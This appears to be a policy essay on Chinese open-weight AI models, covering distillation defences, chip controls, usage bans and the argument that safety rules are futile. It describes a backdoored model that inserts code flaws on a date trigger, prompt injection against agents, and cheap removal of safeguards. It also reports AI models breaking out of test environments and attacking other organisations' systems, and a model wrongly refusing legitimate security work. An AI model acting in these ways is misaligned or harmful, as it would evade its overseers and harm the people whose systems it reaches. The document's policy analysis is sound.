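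As one defence, Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. It also prevents API users from changing earlier parts of a conversation around hidden reasoning, because such changes are a common way to trick the model into revealing it. This restriction covers new accounts on several models and all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's support page, where the company acknowledges that such changes also have legitimate uses. Anthropic also bans accounts it links to copying and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

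A 90% reduction would still leave a very large campaign with useful material. Alibaba would still have the equivalent of about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. Companies can also buy transcripts from resellers or copy a less protected model, as Z.ai allegedly did. Anthropic's defences would therefore work better if other American developers adopted similar ones.

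The countermeasures may help researchers estimate how much distillation matters. If Chinese models trained after October fall further behind, that would suggest copying had been important, while if they keep pace, it probably mattered less. The chip rule complicates the comparison because it came only five weeks later and could also cause Chinese models to fall behind.

### The value of these controls for safety

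Extra months help defenders only if they use them. If chip controls and defences against distillation lengthened the lag from five months to eight, an organisation that needed eight months to repair its software could finish in time. A few months would help much less in biology.

Chip controls do not distinguish between careful and careless developers. A Chinese company that tests every model with no guardrails in place needs the same licence as one that tests nothing, and both may publish any model they train. The conditions that Baker McKenzie describes for selling H200s to China cover American supply, independent testing and checks on customers, but not the safety of the models buyers train. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing chip restrictions. It justifies the rule on national security grounds and does not mention the release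 of models.

Defences against distillation can be more selective. Fable's safeguards apparently stopped Z.ai from copying its hacking skills, while leaving Fable available for ordinary programming. But hiding a model's reasoning deprives outside researchers of material they could use to study how models think. Lambert recalls that important early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, before Google hid the model's reasoning, probably to prevent distillation.

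Both kinds of control could also make Chinese officials less willing to cooperate on safety. A request from the US government to delay a dangerous release looks less sincere when that government is also trying to slow China's whole AI industry, and Chinese officials may see safety standards as another way to slow it. The size of this effect is hard to judge. DeepSeek published its safety policy two weeks after the chip rule took effect, so the rule did not stop that company from committing to more testing.

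## Limits on the use of Chinese models in the United States and elsewhere

A government can also discourage its own companies from using Chinese models that are already public. One worry is that a company using such a model may face data leaks, hidden flaws, censorship or dependence on the developer. Another is that attackers anywhere can use the model against companies that have never used it.

If the United States barred American companies from using GLM-5.3, an insurer in Ohio would remove the model from its claims system and no longer have to worry about flaws in the code the model writes. The ban would not stop a criminal abroad, who would still have the weights and could run them on a rented machine to break into the insurer's network. It could even leave the insurer worse off if its security staff had been using GLM-5.3 to look for weaknesses.

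### What a company risks by using a Chinese model

Whether a company's data goes to China depends mainly on who runs the model. According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, thinks safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not who made the model. DeepSeek's app and website send users' conversations to DeepSeek, but a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia sends it no data. In April 2025 the House select committee on China called the app and website a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

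Samm Sacks is right about data, but a model's learned behaviour comes with the weights. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that a locally hosted Chinese model may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. He adds that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Such distortions matter a great deal in a search engine or a school, but much less in a program that summarises delivery complaints.

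Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The security firm CrowdStrike gave R1 programming tasks and varied the background details in the prompts. It ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not explain the results. With neutral prompts, 19% of R1's programs had severe security flaws. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A company with no reason to mention Tibet would avoid the increase, but the 19% rate would still be a concern. R1 is almost two years old, and newer models may behave differently.

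A developer could also plant a trigger, a specific input that makes a model misbehave. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a company that tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

War on the Rocks points out that a model with such a trigger can pass leading safety benchmarks. The article also cites the security firm Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers the whole site and a suspicious file need not involve a trigger in the weights. None of this research shows that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger.

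There is better evidence of an ordinary weakness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing instructions to forward the user's passwords. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. A company can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can access, which is sensible with an American model too.

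### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published a 50-page report called *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They had begun their investigation in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July.

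According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the two committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed-door meetings with federal agencies and academics. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases are therefore examples of how American companies use Chinese models and can't be used to estimate how many do.

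Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that user data is much less likely to reach China when a company runs the models on American servers.

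The committees reached five main findings, and outsiders can check some of them more easily than others.

| Finding | Main evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but the use is hard to track | Chinese models' 41% share of a year's downloads on the leading model-sharing site; the three companies' answers | The downloads, but few of the companies' answers |
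| Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption | A ranking that put the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones | The ranking |
| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models | An advisory by three US agencies; a Forbes report that American firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year | The accusations, but not the intelligence behind them |
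| Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent | State policy, state funding and low prices | The policies, though the motive is partly an inference |
| The risks are increasing | Research on insecure code; tests of GLM-5.3 | Published test results |

The finding on dependence is the most debatable. The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that a model is harder to remove, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. But DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, and could switch away from most others almost immediately. A Chinese developer also cannot take back weights a company has already downloaded, and can only refuse to supply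 the next version or charge for it.

The finding on growing risks combines dangers to users with dangers from attackers. The committees report that people could reduce GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This matters for anyone an attacker might target, but it makes the model no riskier to use for a company that leaves its own copy's safeguards in place. The committees also found a Chinese military tender from July that required a cyber training facility to use DeepSeek. The tender shows that the Chinese military also benefits from the models, but it doesn't show that Airbnb's copy of Qwen is unsafe.

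The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. They also want the federal government to fund American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically and create a standard for tracing a model's origin. The proposed bans would probably not cover Airbnb's customer service.

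### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI, the agencies behind the third finding, had published their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), on 8 September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and think the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", resellers that help customers get round American companies' geographic restrictions.

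In their three main recommendations, the agencies address American AI developers and do not ask other businesses to stop using Chinese models. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts and requests, share what they learn with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but all three came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, which had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3. That would be enough time for some late fine-tuning, but not for the main training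 run. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any one model, but they do not refute the general charge, for which Anthropic has published its own evidence.

### Testing and disclosure

Testing is the mildest option, and it is already under way. Remler counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026. The results of CAISI's tests with the British on Kimi K3 came out within days, but he recalls that its early results on R1 went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. He estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year.

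Public tests help with both worries without restricting anyone's use of the models. Companies can see which models to avoid, and defenders can see which attacks to expect. But CAISI tests the version the developer published, while a company may run one that it or someone else has fine-tuned. Businesses may also assume that their cloud provider has done the checking. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

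Disclosure rules would put more pressure on users of Chinese models. The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use these models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November carried by The Jerusalem Post. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list that would show buyers which models a product contains.

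Buyers can reasonably want to know whether a product contains a Chinese model. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. But Remler argues that a label means little without public test results. "Contains a Chinese model" describes both a well-tested copy of Qwen on a company's own server and an app that sends everything to Beijing. Such a label gives customers poor information about risk, though officials who hope to discourage use by embarrassing companies may not mind.

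Companies can also disclose a model's origin only if they know it. A seller can rename one of Qwen's many derivatives without mentioning where it came from. A rule could punish companies that knowingly hide the origin, but a small business that buys a renamed model from a supplier may not know that it comes from Qwen.

Even with complete records, officials would have to decide which models count as Chinese. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If only the original weights count, the model is American and needs no label, although it may answer political questions as R1 does. If training on a Chinese model's outputs also counts, an American model could need a label because a few of its training examples came from Qwen.

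### Purchasing bans and the Entity List

A purchasing ban stops government bodies from buying or using Chinese models. The House select committee proposed one for federal agencies and contractors in April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists purchasing bans among the means Washington was using by October. The chairmen's November proposal would apply across federal systems and contract work.

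The case for such a ban is strong where agencies handle sensitive data or run essential services, and governments are normally free to choose their suppliers. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras opposes a general ban but accepts that the government may decline to buy particular AI products or favour American ones.

Contractors would find the ban harder to follow. A company that supplies software to the Navy might need to know whether any programmer at the company or its suppliers had used Composer 2. Officials could limit the ban to work done specifically for the government, but Remler notes that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. Without the waivers, a federal laboratory might be unable to run GLM-5.3 to learn how to defend against it.

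The Entity List is a more aggressive measure. It restricts American exports to a listed company but not Americans' use of what the company publishes, though supporters of the list sometimes suggest otherwise. Z.ai is on the list, but the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, and it published GLM-5.3 about 19 months after it was listed.

Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would still make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, and might scare off some customers. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved the listing but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also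 threatened sanctions over distillation. Those could go further than the Entity List and bar Americans from doing any business with a company, but a user who downloads free weights may not be doing business with it.

### A general ban

The United States has not banned private companies from using Chinese models, but officials have considered narrower measures aimed at the companies that host them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes a July Axios report on a proposed executive order that would have made American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept liability if attackers compromised them. The Commerce Department also circulated draft rules under its powers over technology supply chains. Neither measure went ahead, and by July officials preferred a "slower and more durable" effort to discourage use.

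A ban would take effect before companies came to depend on Chinese models, and large hosts and well-known businesses would mostly obey it. It would therefore reduce Americans' exposure to hidden flaws and political distortion. But the government would struggle to find copies on private servers. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. If the ban covered these models, an American company might break the law by using a European product. If it didn't cover them, companies could avoid the ban by switching to a derivative.

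Startups would bear much of the burden of restrictions on Chinese models. In July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The survey was not limited to Chinese models, but these are popular with cost-conscious developers. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their share in American business as a whole is probably lower, because companies with long-term contracts for closed models have less reason to use OpenRouter.

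American laboratories that sell closed models would gain from a ban. David Sacks, the White House's outside AI adviser, accused the leading ones of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Their commercial interest is a good reason to rely on public tests rather than on their warnings, though the warnings may still be true.

A ban on sharing weights would also raise free-speech objections. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had violated the free-speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights have a weaker claim to protection than code, because people cannot read them to learn the author's ideas, and the government could argue that it was regulating what the weights do. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January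 2025 because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on weights that an American company runs on its own server.

### Remler's proposal to test, standardise and restrict

Remler thinks a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He proposes that CAISI and its foreign counterparts test Chinese models quickly and publish the results. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would then work with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model. The standards would cover how easily attackers can bypass a model's safeguards or hijack its agents, whether the model has hidden triggers, and whether it repeats a foreign adversary's political positions.

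NIST cannot make its standards binding, but Remler expects cloud companies and large customers to adopt them and federal purchasing rules to follow, as happened with an earlier NIST standard that is now a condition of many defence contracts. The Commerce Department could then use the test results to restrict particular models, developers or uses. As precedents, it banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in June 2024 and a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars in January 2025.

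The proposal would make restrictions easier to defend in court and to lift from a model that improved. Its weakest part is the political test. Chinese law practically requires developers to train some political restraint into models they offer to the public in China, so a very secure model could still fail. Allies might then conclude that the standard was a trade barrier. Separate results for security and political bias would let a power company check the first and a newspaper check the second. Remler's complaint that Chinese developers do not publish rigorous evaluations has become less true of DeepSeek since he wrote.

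Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a more neutral version of the idea, requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it could enter the market. This would avoid the charge of protectionism. But criminals do not need a model to be approved for the market, so they could still use one that failed the tests once its developer had published the weights.

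### American open models as substitutes

Washington could also give companies an alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the problem as a choice between expensive closed American models and cheap Chinese ones. In early September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

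If Airbnb could get an American model that was as good as Qwen for the same price, it would have little reason to keep using Qwen. Companies would switch without a ban, and nobody would have to trace derivatives. Companies in other countries could switch too, which an American ban could not make them do. The House chairmen say that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, so American developers might need subsidies for years to match Chinese prices. American models would also have to keep improving, or businesses would go back to Chinese ones.

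This policy could increase the danger from attackers. People can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model as easily as from a Chinese one. A subsidised model that was weaker than GLM-5.3 at hacking would add little risk, but a stronger one would give attackers a better tool. The government could reduce this risk by subsidising models that are good at customer service, translation and other business tasks, and by requiring developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Neither step would work as well for programming, because programming and hacking require many of the same skills.

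### Other governments

Outside the United States, governments have acted mostly against DeepSeek's app and online services. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. In February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and South Korea's privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads of its app. Those downloads resumed in April.

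The Italian and South Korean measures were based on DeepSeek's handling of personal data, so they did not stop a company in either country from running the weights on its own server. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning about DeepSeek's app, website and API, but explicitly exempted open models that run locally and have no contact with the company's servers. This is a sensible way to protect data, but it does not address insecure code or political bias in the weights.

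China also restricts American models. It has not approved any for use in the country, although officials have tolerated researchers who reach them through foreign intermediaries. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that the authorities recently told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so Chinese users cannot address that concern by running the models on their own servers.

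## The argument that China's open models make domestic safety rules futile

Some opponents of safety rules think Chinese open-weight models make it pointless to regulate American ones. If a criminal can download GLM-5.3, a law that requires stronger guardrails on American models of similar ability may seem only to raise American companies' costs.

### The argument in five steps

Different people have made different parts of the argument. In its strongest form, it runs as follows:

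1. Safety rules bind only developers within the regulator's reach.
2. Chinese developers will keep publishing models about as capable as the regulated ones.
3. People who can't get what they want from a regulated model will use a Chinese one.
4. The rules therefore reduce risk very little.
5. They also cost the regulating country market share and influence.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), told California's governor that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement as complying with state law, and did not ask for an end to regulation. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review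 Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that a ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate American users, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

Suppose a law makes American developers block requests to find flaws in banking software. A criminal switches to GLM-5.3, and a bank's security team, which has a good reason to make the same request, may switch too. American developers lose customers, and the bank is no safer. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its July break-in for a similar reason. Just Security reports that a closed American model had misclassified the company's requests as hacking and blocked them.

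### From SB 1047 to Kimi K3

American companies made an early version of the argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks before release and to be able to shut down models in their possession. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time to impose new burdens. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. OpenAI (2024) also opposed the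 bill, arguing that federal rules would better protect America's advantage over countries like China. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) pointed out that technology companies had used this kind of argument against regulation since long before the AI boom.

Other critics worried about American open models. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that she expected developers to stop publishing models if they were liable for other people's misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that amendments limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer".

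Most of these objections were about American leadership, the fifth step of the argument. Few people were yet arguing that Chinese models would make the rules useless, though evidence for that claim was starting to appear. In June 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI* listed three top open models, and the two Chinese ones were generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The message did not mention China or open models, but the objection fits today's Chinese models well. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and the Chinese models whose training compute can be estimated used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that California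 kept in SB 53.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 gave the argument new force. In written testimony that year, a witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the release an AI "Sputnik moment" and said that China had caught up. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, concluded more narrowly that R1 exposed weaknesses in American AI policy but did not invalidate chip controls. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban never became law, and California adopted SB 53 later that year.

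When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, anyone could download a model that came close to the best American ones. Opponents of regulation could now argue that safety rules were pointless as well as expensive.

### Whether the rules can reach Chinese developers

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. But like the EU's AI Act, it would have had much more force against a Chinese developer that wanted paying customers than against one that only gave its weights away.

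MacCarthy would use this leverage to make safety tests a condition of access to the American market for every model. He compares critics of this rule to opponents of gun control who say that a ban would leave only outlaws with guns. He argues that governments ban guns anyway, and that American law can reach the hosting sites and cloud companies through which most people get models.

That would work for ordinary businesses and careless users. It would do less against determined attackers, because smugglers have to supply each gun separately, while a single surviving copy of a model's weights can be duplicated for everyone. MacCarthy's other comparison, with illegal images and pirated films, is closer because these are also files. Bans make them harder to find but do not eliminate them.

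The first step is therefore largely right about punishing a Chinese developer, but American lawmakers have also limited the reach of their laws by setting compute thresholds that current Chinese models probably don't reach. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover more Chinese models.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Chinese developers have so far kept publishing strong models, but these trail the best closed models by several months, so they are only roughly as capable as the regulated ones.

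Future releases depend partly on the Chinese government. Meinhardt and colleagues' Stanford HAI study found that its support had contributed substantially to China's open models but might not continue. After K3's release, The Wire China suggested that limits on open-weight models "may now be necessary". Officials have since proposed export controls, DeepSeek has set conditions for publishing its most dangerous models, and Alibaba has kept its flagship closed.

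Safety concerns have not yet stopped a major Chinese release, and the argument holds even if only one developer is willing to publish. If DeepSeek holds back a model but Z.ai publishes one that is just as capable, attackers can use that one instead. Lawmakers should therefore expect more strong Chinese open models, but it would be a mistake to give up on rules for closed models because of releases that may never happen.

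### When people can switch to another model

Legitimate users switch models easily. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Low prices probably explain more of this rise than safety rules do, but a developer who will switch to save money will probably also switch to avoid a refusal.

Attackers can switch models too, though not always to a Chinese one. The South Korean bank attacker also used Grok, and when Fable 5's safeguards hindered Z.ai, the company allegedly switched to less protected American models. When a model refuses a request, people look for any capable model with weaker safeguards. A rule that covered every American developer would remove some of their options, even if Chinese models remained available.

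Switching to an open-weight model also works only if that model can do the task. An attacker who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have must get past their guardrails or wait until an open-weight model has it.

Many dangers do not involve a user choosing a model. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked the security systems of three organisations. Just Security reports that neither company noticed until days or weeks later. MacCarthy describes a similar incident in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. American rules on how companies contain models during tests could make such accidents less likely even though anyone can download GLM-5.3.

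Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, according to MacCarthy, though it did not break into anyone else's site. Chinese laboratories can therefore have accidents that American law does not prevent, but preventing accidents at American laboratories is still beneficial.

A spy who stole the weights of an unreleased American model would likewise have abilities that no open-weight model could yet offer, without the provider's guardrails.

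### What a delay is worth

The fourth step assumes that a few months' delay is almost worthless. That may be right for a single ability. If closed models can first write a new kind of exploit in January and an open-weight model can do it in June, guardrails on the closed models have kept that ability from most attackers for only five months.

But closed models keep improving. By June they can do things that open-weight models will not match until November. If the lag stays at five months and the guardrails mostly work, most attackers stay five months behind the closed models, and defenders can use that time to prepare for each new capability.

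Tests of American models also give warning of what Chinese open models may soon be able to do. If a developer finds in January that its new model can take over a small corporate network, companies and governments know roughly how long they have to prepare for an open-weight model that can do the same. They lose this warning if the law does not require the test or the developer keeps the result secret. China's releases therefore make domestic testing more useful, because the developer will soon be unable to control the danger.

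A delay of a few months helps much less in biology, so rules for closed models cannot be the main protection against biological attacks, but that does not make them futile.

### What safety rules cost

There is little direct evidence of what compliance costs, partly because SB 53 has applied for less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that testing would cost a large developer $25 million, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future flagship model. People at AI companies said that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of the training cost, and the essay allows another 1% for stricter rules later.

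The essay also estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. A 2% increase in costs from these rules would reduce that lead to about 9.8 times. Even if the 2% estimate is several times too low, the United States would keep its lead.

Delays could matter more than money. If testing delayed every release by two weeks, a four-month American lead would shrink to three and a half months. The lead would not shrink further with each release, because developers could train the next model while testing the last. A rule that stopped training for two months would halve the lead. Anthropic has voluntarily accepted a delay of about two months to its next training run.

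The capability lag shows no clear effect from SB 53. The general lag has barely changed since before the law applied, and the cybersecurity lag has shortened. But many things affect both lags, and the law's effect is probably too small to separate from the rest.

Selling chips to China could affect the American lead in AI far more than safety rules would. The Astral Codex Ten essay cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that one proposal to allow sales would have left the United States with about twice China's computing power. Someone who opposes a testing rule because of China should therefore worry much more about chip sales. The essay criticises David Sacks, then a White House adviser, for opposing both safety regulation and chip controls.

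Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, objects to the fifth step for a different reason. He argues that AI abilities spread too quickly for any country to gain a lasting lead by deregulating, and cites a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This rapid spread weakens the case for sacrificing safety to stay ahead, but it also makes delay less valuable, because attackers catch up just as quickly. Abiri adds that good regulation often helps innovation, though much of the research he cites is about environmental rules and may not apply to AI.

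### Which rules the argument defeats

The argument is much stronger against some rules than others.

| Rule | Main harm it addresses | Can Chinese open models defeat its purpose? | Likely cost to American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on American open release | Misuse of published American weights | Mostly, unless the American model is well ahead | High |
| Duty to test and report | Misuse and accidents | Partly for misuse, not for accidents | Low if testing is quick |
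| Security for unreleased weights | Theft | No | Low, and it protects their lead |
| Limits on internal use of the strongest models | Accidents and loss of control inside the company | No | Low for containment, high if they slow research |

A ban on American open release would achieve the least. Attackers who could not download an American model would download a stronger Chinese one. Just Security argues that the ban would probably not slow China either, and that governments, universities and startups abroad would build on Chinese models. A ban would make more sense for an American model that was well ahead of every open-weight rival, because nothing similar would be available for months. A law could cover this case by comparing each new model with the best one already published, as DeepSeek's policy does, and adding a limit that does not change when competitors publish.

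The argument mostly fails against a duty to test and report. Such a duty would help companies catch dangerous behaviour before release and would warn defenders, even though it would not stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes two versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic supported one that required independent tests every six months and public reports, and that let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. The stricter version would cost more but make it harder for a company to hide a bad result.

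People who worry about China have especially good reason to support security rules for unreleased weights. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect these weights from theft and tampering. This is weaker than requiring a minimum standard of security, and a state spy agency might get past the defenses of a company that had only described its precautions. A minimum standard would protect Americans from misuse of stolen models and American companies from losing their most valuable property.

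Limits on internal use are harder to judge because the term covers very different rules. Keeping a model off the internet during dangerous tests is a small burden and would have prevented some of the accidents of 2026. Restricting how far a company may use its strongest model to design the next one could slow its research substantially. Chinese competitors could gain from the delay, so the fifth step of the argument applies even though the first four do not. A regulator would need good evidence of danger before imposing such a restriction.

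### The open letter of July 2026

After K3's release, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter defending open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) never mentions China. The letter argues that open weights make AI cheaper, give customers more control and let many people find and fix a model's faults. It accepts that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to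 stop the government from limiting open models in the name of safety, and finds worry about such limits reasonable after the Fable 5 shutdown.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on its website on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

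Amodei therefore accepts the futility argument against a ban on use, but not against safety tests. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to open weights and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He also wants tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

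The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested, since neither wants a general ban and both accept that publication cannot be undone. They disagree about who benefits from wide access to powerful models. The signatories emphasise the benefits to defenders, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain, especially in biology. Neither text gives much evidence for its view.

They also disagree about when to act. The signatories favour testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests before release. He has the better case for the most capable models, because nobody can recall a published model once it has caused harm. But he does not say how capable a model must be before the tests apply, or what should happen to one that fails.

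### Who gains from each position

Both sides have money at stake. Open models create customers for Nvidia's chips (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*), while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on those chips. Replit, a coding company that does not make its own models, signed the letter, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models.

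OpenAI's position is less obvious, because it sells closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer.

Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would gain from restrictions on open competitors. Chip controls and defences against distillation would also hold back its Chinese rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic was trying to protect its business. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, though a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

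The letter's supporters appear to have gained an exemption from safety review as well as protection from a ban. MacCarthy reports that the federal government's new voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of the industry's campaign. He sees no reason why Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 should spare the model the checks that a closed version would face. The exclusion gives the least scrutiny to models that nobody can withdraw after release, and a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

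### The same argument in China

Opponents of restraint in China can make the same argument about American models. If Beijing stopped Moonshot and DeepSeek from publishing their models, they can say, American companies would still have stronger ones, and users in other countries would turn to those. China would lose influence without making the world much safer. A senior engineer at Z.ai made part of this argument when he said that open release changed little because the United States already had better models.

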